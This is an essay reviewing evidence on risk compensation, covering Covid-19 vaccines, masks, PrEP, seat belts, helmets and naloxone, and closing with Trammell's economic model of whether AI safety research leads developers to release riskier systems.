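In theory, the vaccine news gave forward-looking people a reason to be more careful, but Andersson and colleagues think optimism outweighed it. Without a vaccine, avoiding infection in December might only postpone it, whereas with one a few weeks or months away, avoiding infection until then could mean never catching the virus unprotected. People who had read the news were more inclined to expect life to start looking normal by February, although their estimates of how long the pandemic would last did not change significantly.

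A response like this is worse than ordinary compensation because there is no direct benefit yet to offset any extra exposure. But the experiment measured only what people said they would do, minutes after reading good news. Andersson and colleagues point out that such intentions correlate with real behaviour, such as buying a mask. This correlation shows that people who give more cautious answers also tend to act more cautiously, but it doesn't show that a small shift in someone's answers changes what they do the following week.

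Another experiment suggests that wording matters. In *A call for caution regarding infection‐acquired COVID‐19 immunity*, intentions to keep a distance averaged 3.98 in the control group and 3.70 in a group that considered itself immune, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. A group given a more cautious version of the same scenario averaged 4.01. Hygiene intentions hardly differed between the groups, perhaps because handwashing takes so little effort that people gain little by stopping.

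### The same people before and after vaccination

In a British survey from December 2020, 40% of respondents intended to comply less with the government's guidelines, or stop complying, after vaccination. Wright, Steptoe and colleagues (2021), in *Do people reduce compliance with COVID-19 guidelines following vaccination?*, checked whether people did comply less once vaccinated. They used monthly answers from 22,460 adults between October 2020 and March 2021, and matched people vaccinated in January with similar people vaccinated in February or not yet vaccinated.

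Compliance rose in all the groups as Britain's second wave grew, and it did not rise significantly less among the vaccinated. But the study was less likely to detect risk compensation because the country was in a strict lockdown, the vaccinated participants were mostly older, and the sample was more law-abiding than the public.

Buckell, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied a far larger and more representative sample in *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK*, and followed it until September 2021, as the rules changed. All 161,309 working-age adults in their analysis got vaccinated at some point, so differences between people who accept and refuse vaccines could not distort the result. They tested whether each person's number of contacts rose faster after the first dose than before it.

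People mostly did not respond to Covid-19 vaccination by mixing more with others. The share of survey respondents reporting physical contact with a child from another household rose by 4.8 percentage points per 100 days before the dose and by 4.7 after it. Visits to other people's homes, if anything, grew more slowly after vaccination. Physical contact with adults jumped briefly around the day of the injection, most likely because of the injection itself. Only 36% of people reported any physical contact with an adult in the week of their vaccination, though all of them must have had some, so the survey probably missed many other contacts too.

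Buckell and colleagues did find that behaviour changed with the share of the local population that had been vaccinated. As coverage rose, the modelled chance of physical contact with someone over 70 went from almost zero to between 10 and 15%, and the chance that a worker went out to work rose from 18% to 62%.

People may plausibly care more about the risk around them than about whether they themselves are vaccinated, especially if they are young and mainly worried about infecting their parents. But coverage rose in every region over the same months in which the government lifted restrictions, so the effects of the two are very hard to separate. The same model estimates that the share of workers and students commuting by public transport fell from 43% to 7% as coverage rose, although people reported using it in only 11% of survey visits overall. This suggests that the model did not cleanly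 separate the effect of vaccination from other changes over the same period. Buckell and colleagues accept that they cannot distinguish people's own judgement of the risk from their response to new guidance.

### Eligibility by date of birth

South Korea provided a cleaner test. People born in 1961 or earlier could get a first dose from early June 2021, while those born later had to wait until 26 July. In the weeks between, the two groups' vaccination rates differed by 66 percentage points. *Risk Compensation after COVID-19 Vaccination* (Hwang, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) compared their behaviour using records from a credit card company and an airline, which do not depend on people reporting their own behaviour honestly.

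The card data covered 394,930 people, who made about one in-person purchase every two days. Eligibility did not increase these purchases, and the data were precise enough to detect a rise of 1.57%. About two-thirds of people got vaccinated because they became eligible, so that would correspond to a rise of about 2.4% among them. Flights did not increase either, but this result is much noisier because people rarely fly. A survey of 3,018 people born in 1961 and 1962 found no change in how often they met others, ate out or went to the gym.

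Card spending is an imperfect measure of risk-taking, because the records cannot show whether someone sat closer to a friend or stayed longer. The rules also left less room for compensation than usual, since masks were compulsory, restaurants had to close by 10pm for most of the period, and private gatherings had a size limit. In Hedlund's terms, people had a motive to relax but only partial control. But they could still travel and eat out as often as they liked, so a strong urge to make up for lost time should have been visible in the card records.

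Japan gave priority for vaccination to people born before April 1957, and *Investigating the causal effects of COVID-19 vaccination* (Chen, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2024) used that date in the same way. Being born before it raised the chance of having had two doses by 47 percentage points in July 2021. None of 14 behaviours changed significantly, but the margins of error are wide. For example, vaccination could have made people anywhere from 17 points less likely to avoid crowds to 5 points more likely. The estimate for mask-wearing was more precise and also showed no significant change, which is unsurprising because 98% of respondents wore masks.

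American data show a similar result. In *The Ex-Ante Moral Hazard Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines*, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) compared people just above and below 65, the age at which many became eligible early. They also compared states that made the same age group eligible at different times. Neither comparison showed vaccinated people taking fewer precautions.

### Studies that did find people relaxing

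Some studies did find signs of risk compensation. Chen and colleagues cite one from England and Wales that compared the same people at different times and found more contact outside the household and more non-essential shopping after vaccination. They also cite an analysis of 107 countries in which people moved around more where vaccine coverage was higher. In a Chinese study, *Investigating the Links Between Vaccination Against COVID-19 and Public Attitudes*, vaccinated people kept more than a metre from others 1.24 fewer times a day. China had very few cases at the time, so standing closer may have added almost no risk.

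Vaccinated people in Jazan, Saudi Arabia, reported taking every precaution less than they had before their injections, according to *Assessing Continuity of Adherence to Precautionary Measures for COVID-19 among Vaccinated People*. But fatigue with the rules could also explain the drop.

Vaccine passes create a different problem. *The importance of sustained compliance with physical distancing during COVID-19 vaccination rollout* notes that many Dutch people who felt little threat from the virus got vaccinated because they needed a QR code to enter restaurants and entertainment venues. If they then ate out more, the code was the cause, since they had got the vaccine in order to go to restaurants.

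*Bias assessment of a test-negative design study of COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness*, a British study, provides the most useful evidence of risk compensation, because it also checks whether the extra risk did any harm. In the study, 5.2% of people said they mixed more after their first dose, and 15.6% after their second, when they had full protection and mixing more was sensible. Those who mixed more after the first dose were no more likely to have caught Covid-19 than the rest (odds ratio 0.92, 95% interval 0.68 to 1.24).

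Studies that deal better with selection tend to find less compensation. The strong designs show fairly convincingly that people did not sharply increase their socialising after their own injection. But these designs all compare vaccinated people with others who were about to be vaccinated. If the arrival of vaccines made everyone relax together, as the Swedish experiment suggests it might, these comparisons would miss it. They also cover only a few months, when many rules still applied to everybody.

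### Masks and false security

Fear of risk compensation influenced mask policy from the start. The World Health Organization did not recommend that the public wear masks until June 2020, partly because it had no randomised trials and partly because it worried that masks would create a false sense of security. Critics of masks predicted that wearers would stop keeping their distance and spread the virus more than before.

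*Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) tested this in 600 villages in rural Bangladesh. In half of them, staff handed out free masks, reminded people in public to wear them, and recruited imams and other local leaders to set an example. Plainclothes observers then spent an hour at a time at markets, tea stalls, restaurant entrances, main roads and mosques, recording who wore a mask properly and who stood at least an arm's length from everyone else.

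| | Control villages | Mask villages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wearing a mask properly | 13.3% | 42.3% |
| Keeping an arm's length from others | 24.1% | 29.2% |

Distancing rose by 5 percentage points overall and by 7 in markets. Observers counted about as many people outdoors in both sets of villages, so changes in crowd size are unlikely to have distorted these figures. In mosques nobody in either group kept a distance, because worshippers pray shoulder to shoulder, so distancing there could not fall. Symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9.5%, which includes the effect of any change in behaviour.

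This is strong evidence that a mask campaign need not make people careless, but weaker evidence about masks themselves. The campaign also included a video in which the prime minister and a cricket star urged people to wear masks, and Abaluck and colleagues think that distancing rose because villagers came to take the virus more seriously. A law that makes people wear masks without changing how seriously they take the virus might have a different effect. The observers also did not follow individuals over time, so they could not see whether a particular man stood closer to others once he had a mask on. The experiment by Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, mentioned earlier, found that people did. Both results can be true if the campaign's message increased distancing by more than the masks reduced it.

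### When going back to normal becomes a net risk

Much of the behaviour these studies count as compensation is what the vaccines were meant to allow. A grandmother who sees her grandchildren again after her second dose takes on some risk, but the visit is worth far more to her. Taking fewer precautions is not a harm in itself, as with people on PrEP who stop using condoms, and it defeats the measure only if the added exposure outweighs the protection or if other people bear the risk.

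Protection against an infection can also change after people have adjusted to it. Suppose a vaccine at first prevents 90% of infections and 95% of severe illness, and a vaccinated man triples his contacts. Then immunity wanes or a new variant arrives, and the figures drop to 50% and 80%, but he keeps his contacts at the higher level. The table shows his risks as a share of what they were when he was unvaccinated and careful.

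| | Protection | Risk with old contacts | Risk with three times the contacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infection, at first | 90% | 10% | 30% |
| Infection, later | 50% | 50% | 150% |
| Severe illness, at first | 95% | 5% | 15% |
| Severe illness, later | 80% | 20% | 60% |

His decision was reasonable when he made it. Later he is 50% more likely to catch the virus than he was before the vaccine, even though his behaviour has not changed since that decision. He is still better off, because his risk of severe illness is 40% lower than it was before the vaccine. The people he infects may be worse off, particularly if they are old or could not be vaccinated. With three times the contacts, his risk of infection stays at or below its pre-vaccine level only while the vaccine prevents at least 67% of cases.

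The table also assumes that each contact stays equally risky. If everyone triples their contacts, more people carry the virus and each contact becomes riskier, so the true break-even increase in contacts is smaller than the table shows. Ioannidis (2021) modelled how risk compensation reduces a vaccine's benefit in *Benefit of COVID-19 vaccination accounting for potential risk compensation*. According to Hwang and colleagues, he found that a 3.2-fold rise in exposure would halve the benefit of even a highly effective vaccine.

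A dose takes about two weeks to give good protection, so anyone who relaxes their precautions before then increases their exposure without yet being well protected. Buckell and colleagues recall that the Dutch health minister nevertheless suggested people could go partying the day after a single dose of the Janssen vaccine. Infections rose slightly in the first weeks after vaccination in Britain, Israel and Japan, and some researchers attributed this to relaxed behaviour, though they had no direct evidence of it.

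People cannot feel a vaccine wearing off, so they are unlikely to notice on their own that they should be more careful again. Governments, however, can track infections and reverse their policies. South Korea kept most of its restrictions until November 2021, when it adopted a policy called "living with COVID-19". Restaurants could open around the clock, and gatherings of up to ten or twelve people were allowed, depending on the region. The Omicron variant spread in December, and the policy did not last long.

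## How often compensation is large, and when

The table compares the main cases from the earlier sections, ordered roughly from the smallest offset to the largest. Few studies measured both the direct effect and the change in behaviour, so most of the offset shares are rough estimates and several are upper limits.

| Measure | Direct effect | Measured response | Rough offset share | Who bore added risk | Design |
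| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask campaign, Bangladesh | Unknown; infections fell 9.5% overall | 5 points more distancing | Below 0 | Nobody evident | Strong: randomised villages |
| Covid-19 vaccine, South Korea | About 90% | No more shopping in person; a rise above 2.4% unlikely | Near 0 | Nobody evident | Strong: birth-date cut-off |
| HPV vaccine, Ontario | About 80% | Pregnancies down 1% (−21% to +23%) | Near 0, at most about 6% | Nobody evident | Strong: birth-date cut-off |
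| PrEP, taken reliably | 92% | 0–30% more exposure | 0–3% | Partners, through other STIs | Strong: open randomised trial |
| Male circumcision | About 60% | 17% more sexual contacts in one trial, little change in two | Up to about 9% | Possibly female partners | Strong: open randomised trials |
| NASCAR safety changes | 10%, by assumption | Up to 3.8% more recklessness | Up to a third | Rivals, pit crews, spectators | Moderate |
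| PrEP, often missed | 44% | 0–30% more exposure | 0–38% | Partners, through other STIs | Strong: open randomised trial |
| Seat belts | 45% | None visible at the roadside | 0–50% | Possibly some pedestrians | Moderate: staggered laws |
| Airbags, Washington State | 20–40% of injuries | Not observed | 0–50%, very imprecise | Unknown | Weak |
| Antilock brakes | 10–15% | Faster driving, closer following | 40–60% for all crashes, more for fatal ones | Drivers themselves, cars behind | Mixed |
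| Faster acceleration at a junction | 0.50 seconds of margin | Gaps 0.37 seconds shorter | 74% | Oncoming drivers too | Small experiment |
| Early Formula One safety changes | Unknown | More reckless driving | About 100% | Drivers | Moderate |
| Painted pedestrian crossings | Unknown | Less care, presumably | Possibly over 100% | Pedestrians | Weak |

The best-designed studies are nearly all in the upper half, where the offsets are small. But part of this pattern arises because the same increase in risky behavior offsets a larger share of a small benefit. Antilock brakes had a small direct effect, so a rise of only 4 to 11% in risky driving would explain why crashes fell by 6% instead of the predicted 10 to 15%. Men on PrEP could have increased their exposure by 30% and offset only 3% of its 92% protective effect.

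A fairer comparison uses ε, defined earlier as how strongly exposure responds to added safety. It equals ln(1 + *g*) divided by −ln(1 − *e*), and is 1 when extra exposure cancels the whole benefit. For a weak safety measure, the offset share is roughly ε.

| Measure | Cut in harm | Rise in exposure | ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covid-19 vaccine | 90% | At most 2.4% | 0.01 |
| PrEP, taken reliably | 92% | At most 30% | 0.10 |
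| HPV vaccine | 80% | At most 23% | 0.13 |
| Male circumcision | 66% | 17% | 0.15 |
| NASCAR safety changes | 10% | At most 3.8% | 0.35 |
| Seat belts | 45% | At most 40% | 0.56 |
| Antilock brakes | 10–15% | 4–11% | 0.4–0.6 |

The figures for belts and brakes assume that changes in driving explain the entire shortfall, which is doubtful, especially for belts. The circumcision figure comes from the trial with the clearest compensation, though the laboratory tests in Kisumu could not rule out a larger response. Even so, people seem to respond more strongly to safer vehicles than to medical protection, and the greater effectiveness of the medicines explains only part of the difference.

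### Counting studies of bicycle helmets

In *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies that bear on whether cyclists take more risks when they feel protected by a helmet, as opponents of compulsory helmets often argue. Eighteen studies did not support this argument, three were mixed and two supported it. In ten of the studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than cyclists without.

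That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only three of the studies observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet. Most of the others compared people who wear helmets with people who do not, so they mainly show who chooses to wear one. In one, children who rode without helmets scored 31.5% higher on a scale of drinking, smoking, skipping school and bullying, a difference that helmets are unlikely to have caused. In Bordeaux, men with helmets rode at 19.2 km/h and men without at 16.8, but the gap appeared only where traffic was slow, and faster riders may have been more likely to wear helmets.

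The two supportive studies came from the same laboratory, and neither observed how cyclists ride. In one, the researcher cycled with and without a helmet and found that motorists passed closer when he wore it. In the other, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap, and those in the helmet took more risks in a computer game about inflating a balloon. This is an odd kind of risk compensation, because the helmet did not make the game safer.

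The three studies that observed a change were Norwegian experiments. In one, 35 cyclists rode 0.4 km downhill with and without a helmet. Regular helmet wearers rode more slowly without one, but people who rarely wore helmets rode at the same speed either way. A second experiment, with 27 people, found the same pattern. A third gave occasional wearers time to get used to a helmet and found no effect on their speed.

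Esmaeilikia and colleagues count all three experiments against risk compensation, arguing that slowing down after taking off a helmet is not the same as speeding up after putting one on. That seems too strict. If regular wearers ride faster with a helmet than without, the helmet may be part of the reason, although riding without familiar equipment may also just feel strange. But a helmet law is aimed at people who do not yet wear one, and none of the experiments found that these people sped up, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest change.

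The review therefore provides some evidence against a large response, but much less than the count of 18 studies to two suggests. Newer studies also continue to support both sides. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, an Israeli study, cites newer research in which cyclists who always wore helmets got into risky situations more often.

### Naloxone and opioid use

Many American states have passed laws to make naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, easier to obtain. Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) estimated in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* that wider access led to more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts without reducing deaths overall, and that deaths in the Midwest rose by 14%.

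They proposed two explanations. Naloxone makes each use less likely to kill, which could encourage riskier use. It also saves people who are addicted, some of whom keep using. Only the first explanation is risk compensation. The second can raise emergency visits and thefts even if nobody changes their behaviour, because someone who would have died may instead go to hospital and later overdose again.

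Leana Wen, then Baltimore's health commissioner, criticized the study in CNBC's *A controversial study suggests anti-overdose med naloxone increases reckless opioid use* (2018), saying that passing a law does not immediately give everyone easy access to naloxone. If few people could get it at first, few had reason to feel safer, and the laws are a poor test of how people respond to the drug.

A 14% rise in deaths would also require a very large behavioral response. If the laws cut the risk of death per use by 10%, dangerous use would have to rise by 27%. That implies an ε of about 2.2, more than three times the highest value in the table above. Some of the people most at risk are addicted, and they might respond unusually strongly. But illicit fentanyl, a far more potent opioid, was spreading through the US in the same years, reaching different regions at different times. Doleac and Mukherjee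 found suggestive evidence that naloxone access increased fentanyl use. It is at least as plausible that fentanyl spread for other reasons and that states with worsening overdoses were quicker to pass the laws.

Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper* reports that a researcher named Alexeev re-examined the version Doleac and Mukherjee published in 2022 and rejected its conclusion. Alexeev noted that earlier and later studies contradict the finding, which nevertheless received wide publicity.

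Even the original result would not justify withholding naloxone. Doleac and Mukherjee estimated no change in deaths for the whole country, and they wrote that health services should prepare for changes in behaviour. They did not share the conclusion of a 2018 opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer, which suggested that drug users might adjust until their risk of death was constant, as in Wilde's theory, and that the coldly logical response would be to stop using naloxone. Whether users take more risks is best treated as unresolved, but a large rise in deaths is unlikely.

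### "Less than half of the direct effect"

Many summaries of risk compensation state that it generally offsets less than half of a measure's direct effect. Think Insights' *Peltzman Effect*, a guide for managers, repeats the claim and credits Wikipedia, which cites Vrolix's review of road safety.

Vrolix's review is weak evidence that compensation usually offsets less than half of a safety measure's benefit. It describes dozens of studies of vehicles and roads but does not calculate the average share offset or count how many studies found a share below half. Its general finding, which Wikipedia also quotes, is that changes in behaviour usually reduce the benefit of a safety programme without eliminating it, which is consistent with an offset either above or below half.

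The closest figure in her chapters on vehicles and roads comes from Christopher Garbacz's study of belt use in New Zealand. He estimated that belts had about half as large an effect on all road deaths as on occupant deaths, and he attributed the difference to extra deaths outside cars. But some of his models used logarithms, so they measured percentage changes. If half the people killed on the roads are in cars, a 20% fall in occupant deaths lowers all deaths by 10% even if drivers do nothing differently. The occupant figure also includes any extra risk belted drivers took with their own lives, so it does not isolate the direct effect of belts.

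Crandall and Graham's (1984) reanalysis of Peltzman, *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, better supports the spirit of the claim. They wrote that the engineering effects of safety devices "appear to swamp the behavioural responses". Vrolix's review misprints "swamp" as "swap", which nearly reverses the meaning.

"Less than half" is mostly right for the cases in the table. It is probably wrong for antilock brakes and some racing, and too pessimistic for very effective medicines, where the offset is closer to a few per cent. Nobody has shown how often it holds across all safety measures.

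### Is the idea refuted, or are the tests too weak?

The paediatrician Pless (2016) argued in *Risk Compensation: Revisited and Rebutted* that the theory remains unproven, that opponents of safety rules use it as a smokescreen, and that policy makers can use it to avoid hard decisions. His main evidence is the large fall in injury deaths. In Canada, injury deaths among children and adolescents stayed near 40 per 100,000 a year from 1920 to 1980 and then dropped to between 15 and 20. This drop should not have happened if people always restored their old level of risk.

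The fall in deaths is a good argument against risk homeostasis (complete compensation). It hardly bears on partial compensation, because deaths would also have fallen if riskier behaviour had cancelled a third of every safety gain. Pless wrote that he did not understand the distinction between complete and partial compensation in this debate, but what his evidence can show depends on it.

One of his examples is childproof medicine packaging. Wilde had claimed that it failed because parents grew careless with bottles they thought were safe. Pless replied that fatal poisonings of young Canadians fell by 47% over 35 years. But he also reported that deaths from other kinds of injury fell by roughly as much, so the fall in poisonings does not show that the packaging worked. A separate American estimate, that such packaging had saved more than 700 children's lives, is better evidence.

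Many people who cite risk compensation against a safety rule never ask how much of the rule's benefit it offsets. Without that number they have no argument against the rule, because an offset of 20% would still leave most of the benefit in place.

Defenders of Peltzman appeal to experience. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* (2023), by someone who studied under him, describes the writer driving more carefully when less protected and reports that many students recognised the same habit in themselves. One reader replied that sceptics had never denied this but doubted that the response cancelled the benefit, and thought the answer would differ from case to case.

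The best-known argument of this kind is a thought experiment by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which carmakers replace the airbag with a sharp spike pointing at the driver's chest. Nearly everyone agrees that people would drive more slowly, so it seems to follow that they drive faster when a belt or airbag makes a crash less deadly.

The spike example implies that belts make drivers less careful, but not that the effect is large. Suppose one crash in 200 normally kills the driver, and the spike makes every crash fatal. With an ε of only 0.1, drivers would cut their risk of crashing by about 41%, which anyone would notice, but deaths would still increase more than a hundredfold. With the same ε, a belt that prevents 45% of deaths would lead drivers to take about 6% more risk, which roadside observers could easily miss, and the belt would keep more than 90% of its benefit.

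Leonard Evans reports in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* that when American states repealed laws requiring motorcycle helmets, deaths rose by about as much as would be expected if riders had not changed their behaviour. By contrast, serious injuries and deaths are less common when roads are slippery, probably because drivers can feel the danger and slow down by more than enough to offset it.

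Defenders can also argue, with some support, that the studies ended too soon. Vrolix describes a Dutch experiment in which people who did not normally wear belts drove faster once they had to. In a follow-up, new wearers showed signs of still adapting, as they drove faster and followed other cars more closely. The later PrEP studies also found more STIs than the earlier ones. But even by 2019, there was no clear rise in deaths outside cars from American belt laws, and circumcised men in Kenya kept their protection for six years.

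Slow adjustment is a fair reason to distrust a three-month study. But the explanation becomes unfalsifiable if defenders use it after every null result, as Wilde's followers tended to do with the target level of risk. It is better to ask how large an effect each study could have missed. For HPV vaccination and reliable use of PrEP, even the largest effect that could have been missed is too small to matter much for the disease itself. For circumcision and seat belts, the data don't rule out an offset of half the benefit or more.

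### Testing Hedlund's conditions

Hedlund expected people to compensate for a measure only if they notice it, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behavior and they are free to do so. These conditions fit many of the cases. Drivers don't notice side beams hidden in car doors, and girls vaccinated against HPV had little motive to change. Antilock brakes and extra acceleration meet all four conditions, and drivers clearly responded to both.

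Drivers also compensate for other road measures that they can see or feel. According to Evans, Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them, but still kept a larger margin against skidding. Vrolix describes a railway crossing where better sight lines led drivers to approach faster, with no demonstrable net gain in safety. When Norwegian authorities lit a dark road, drivers sped up and paid less attention, but the lights still did more good than harm.

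Covid-19 vaccination fits this pattern badly. Vaccinated South Koreans had a strong motive to relax and at least partial control over their risk, but they did not go out more. Circumcision also fits poorly, though less so. The men had the motive and the freedom to take more risks, and most believed they had some protection, but only one of the three trials found a clear change in sexual contacts.

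Neither case strictly contradicts Hedlund, because he named conditions that are necessary for compensation but did not claim they were sufficient. Only clear compensation with one of the conditions missing would prove him wrong, and the table contains no such case. But he set no thresholds for the conditions, so anyone who sees a null result can easily explain it afterward by saying that motivation was too weak.

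Insurance could be a counterexample to Hedlund's conditions, because a policy changes nothing a driver can feel on the road, but the evidence is too inconsistent to overturn them. Vrolix cites an estimate by Cohen and Dehejia that traffic deaths rise by 2% for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured motorists. That is hard to believe, because if the newly insured motorists had caused 1% of deaths before, they would have to become three times as dangerous. Estimates of the effect of no-fault insurance, which limits what careless drivers owe to the people they injure, range from none to over 10% more fatal accidents.

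Quick feedback explains more than the conditions do on their own. Drivers get it from brakes, but nobody gets it from a vaccine or a circumcision. Rune Elvik, whose list of six factors Vrolix summarises, also expects more compensation where people were already taking precautions against the risk in question. That fits PrEP, since men had used condoms largely to avoid HIV. But it does not explain the Covid-19 case, where people had taken more precautions than ever.

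High stakes and competition seem to increase compensation in racing. NASCAR drivers had more accidents after head restraints became compulsory, although feedback alone would predict little response, since a head restraint, like a seat belt, does nothing a driver can feel until a crash. Evans gives one likely reason. Drivers in the Indianapolis 500 had died at 1,400 times the rate per mile of ordinary motorists, so the risk of death was a real deterrent to aggressive passing. Reducing that risk has more effect when it is large and when a pass can win a race.

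A large offset does not require competition, however. Pedestrians at painted crossings were not competing, and ordinary drivers followed the same pattern as taxi drivers on dry roads with antilock brakes. High stakes are not sufficient either, since visiting one's grandchildren during a pandemic was worth a great deal but did not lead to a large offset. The racing evidence also comes from one kind of sport, where competition always appears together with skilled drivers, quick feedback and serious danger, so we cannot tell from it how much each factor contributes.

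### Why nobody knows the true frequency

Counting published cases cannot show how often compensation is large, because researchers do not pick safety measures at random. They look for compensation where they suspect it, and a measure that backfires makes a better story than one that works as expected. Suppose compensation removes more than half the benefit of 10 in every 100 safety measures. If researchers study eight of those 10 but only 20 of the other 90, then 29% of the measures they study will have lost more than half their benefit, compared with 10% of all measures.

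Evans compiled 24 comparisons of expected and actual changes in road safety, with results ranging from larger benefits than expected to reduced safety. They show that almost any outcome is possible, but not how common each one is. Evans used whatever comparisons the literature contained, and researchers rarely study how people drive after improvements that drivers don't notice, such as a stronger door.

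Reviews can add their own selection bias. Vrolix describes much of her section on seat belts as a summary of research supporting the offsetting hypothesis, so a reader who counted the studies there would conclude that belts nearly always make drivers more dangerous. Esmaeilikia and colleagues searched databases systematically, which is much better, but they still counted a survey of schoolchildren the same as an experiment.

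Publication bias probably distorts the published evidence in both directions. Economists have made their names by reporting surprising failures of regulation, while public health researchers may be keener to publish reassuring results about a vaccine or drug they support. Small studies add to the problem, because those that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it.

Citations can spread a mistake. *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* traces how one of the few helmet experiments reached a false conclusion that later writers cited as proof. Critics of the theory make errors too. Pless, for example, had to publish a *Correction* because he had misquoted Gamble and Walker.

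The famous cases are therefore better evidence about *when* compensation is large than about how often.

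## Models of how AI developers respond to safety research

AI companies compete, and they choose how capable a system to release and how widely. Making AI safer could therefore lead them to release systems they would otherwise have held back. Nobody can run a trial that gives safety research to some AI companies and withholds it from others, so most work on this question uses mathematical models. The models can't measure how much of the safety gain developers offset by taking more risk, but they show which facts about developers would lead them to offset only a little of it, or more than all of it.

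### A developer with no upper limit

The economist Philip Trammell published one of the simplest models in 2024. A single developer chooses how capable a system to build and how widely to deploy it, and one number, C, covers both. People outside the company have already done an amount of safety work, S. The system either causes a catastrophe that wipes everyone out or does no harm, and the chance of survival is

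e^(−C/S),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the direct effect of earlier sections. Only the ratio of C to S matters, so if both double, the chance of survival stays the same.

Trammell measures capability by its value to the developer, so each extra unit of C adds the same benefit if all goes well. Catastrophe has a value of zero, and life without the system has a value of k. (Strictly, C = 0 is the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe, so k includes the benefits of harmless AI.) The developer's expected payoff is then

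e^(−C/S)(C + k).

A small increase in C raises the payoff from surviving, C + k, at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k). It lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer adds capability until the two rates are equal, which happens when C + k = S. So it chooses

C = S − k,

or no risky capability at all if S is below k. Putting this choice into the survival formula gives

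chance of survival = e^(−(1 − k/S)).

If k is positive, the chance of survival falls as S rises. For example, if k is 1 and S is 2, the developer chooses C = 1 and the chance of survival is 61%. When S rises to 4, the developer chooses C = 3 and the chance falls to 47%. If it had kept C at 1, the extra safety work would have raised the chance to 78%. The offset share is about 178%, so the safety work backfires.

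It backfires because doubling S makes the developer double C + k, and k doesn't change, so C has to more than double. This developer's ε, the strength of response used earlier, is S/(S − k), which is always above 1. The highest estimate of ε for cars or medicines in the earlier table was about 0.6.

If k is zero, the developer thinks life without the system is no better than catastrophe. It then raises C in proportion to S, and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. Safety work improves that chance only if k is negative, meaning the developer prefers catastrophe to life without the system. Hardly anyone has that preference, so under these assumptions safety work usually makes survival less likely.

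Trammell explains the result by treating capability and survival as two goods that the developer wants. The developer gives up some chance of survival to gain capability, and safety work reduces how much it has to give up. The developer will then probably choose more capability, but its chance of survival may rise or fall. Similarly, if a government makes carrots cheaper, people will probably buy more carrots, but they may buy more or fewer potatoes.

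The exact numbers depend on the formula for survival. If it were 1 − C²/S, the first increases in capability would add almost no risk. With k at 1, survival would still fall as S rose, but it would never drop below 67%, whereas under the original formula it approaches 37%.

The developer's choice is sensible by its own standards. When S rises from 2 to 4, its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9, much as Peltzman's driver gains from arriving earlier. But other people would also die in the catastrophe. The expected payoff falls from 0.67 to 0.61 for someone who values life without the system as highly as the developer does but gets only a tenth of the developer's benefit from capability.

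The model omits the time a developer needs to build and release a more capable system. Until that release, new safety work reduces risk by its full direct effect. The model also omits the developer's own safety work, which a company might do less of when outsiders do more. Economists call this crowding out, and it would reduce the benefit of outside research even if the company released exactly the same systems.

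### When there is little left to gain

Trammell's most important assumption is that the developer can always gain by increasing capability further. In practice, even a company that ignored safety would stop at some level of capability, because of costs or because customers had no use for more. The table shows what happens if C cannot exceed 3, with k still at 1.

| Safety work, S | C with no limit | Survival with no limit | C with a limit of 3 | Survival with a limit of 3 |
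| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With the limit, survival first falls and then rises as safety work increases. The developer reaches the limit when S is 4 and can't respond to safety work beyond that point, so all of the additional work goes into reducing risk.

Safety work may have to increase a lot before survival climbs out of the bottom of the U. Starting from S = 2, it has to triple to 6 before survival gets back to 61%. If the limit on C were 30 instead of 3, S would have to reach 60. Compensation is therefore a much bigger problem when fear of catastrophe keeps a developer's C far below the level it would otherwise choose.

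Trammell thinks this explains much of the difference between racing, ordinary driving and flying. Racing drivers would take far more risks if crashes were harmless, because a little extra speed can win a race. Ordinary drivers gain less from recklessness. An airline that flew as if safety did not matter would save passengers a few minutes and perhaps a little money, so safer planes give airlines almost no reason to fly more dangerously.

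Aviation may have passed through the whole U. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements made flying common enough for many people to die in accidents, and later ones made each flight far safer.

The sharp limit in the table is a simplification. Trammell expects that a real developer would approach its limit gradually, so extra safety would always lead to slightly more capability.

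The effect of safety work also depends on which levels of capability it makes safer. The developer with S at 2 chooses C = 1. If researchers find a technique that halves the danger of capability up to that level but not beyond it, the developer still has no reason to go past 1, and survival rises from 61% to 78%. A technique that halved the danger at every level would lead the developer to choose a higher C, and survival would fall to 47%. Compensation is therefore a reason to work on the systems that companies will deploy anyway. There are also strong reasons to work on the most capable systems, including that they may be the most dangerous and that fewer people may be working on their risks.

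### Do developers hold back at all?

The main objection to applying Trammell's model to AI is that developers show too little restraint. In a reply to Trammell, one critic argued that companies were giving up little for safety and might proceed at full speed until they succeeded or caused a disaster. In that case, they could not respond to safety work by taking more risk, so the work would make everyone safer.

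Trammell largely agreed about the present. He said he did not know whether compensation was a large problem for AI, and that safety concerns were not holding companies far below their limit at the time. But he thought this could change. If a future system promised enormous benefits and carried a large risk of catastrophe, its developer might hold back a great deal, and progress on safety could then lead the developer to go ahead.

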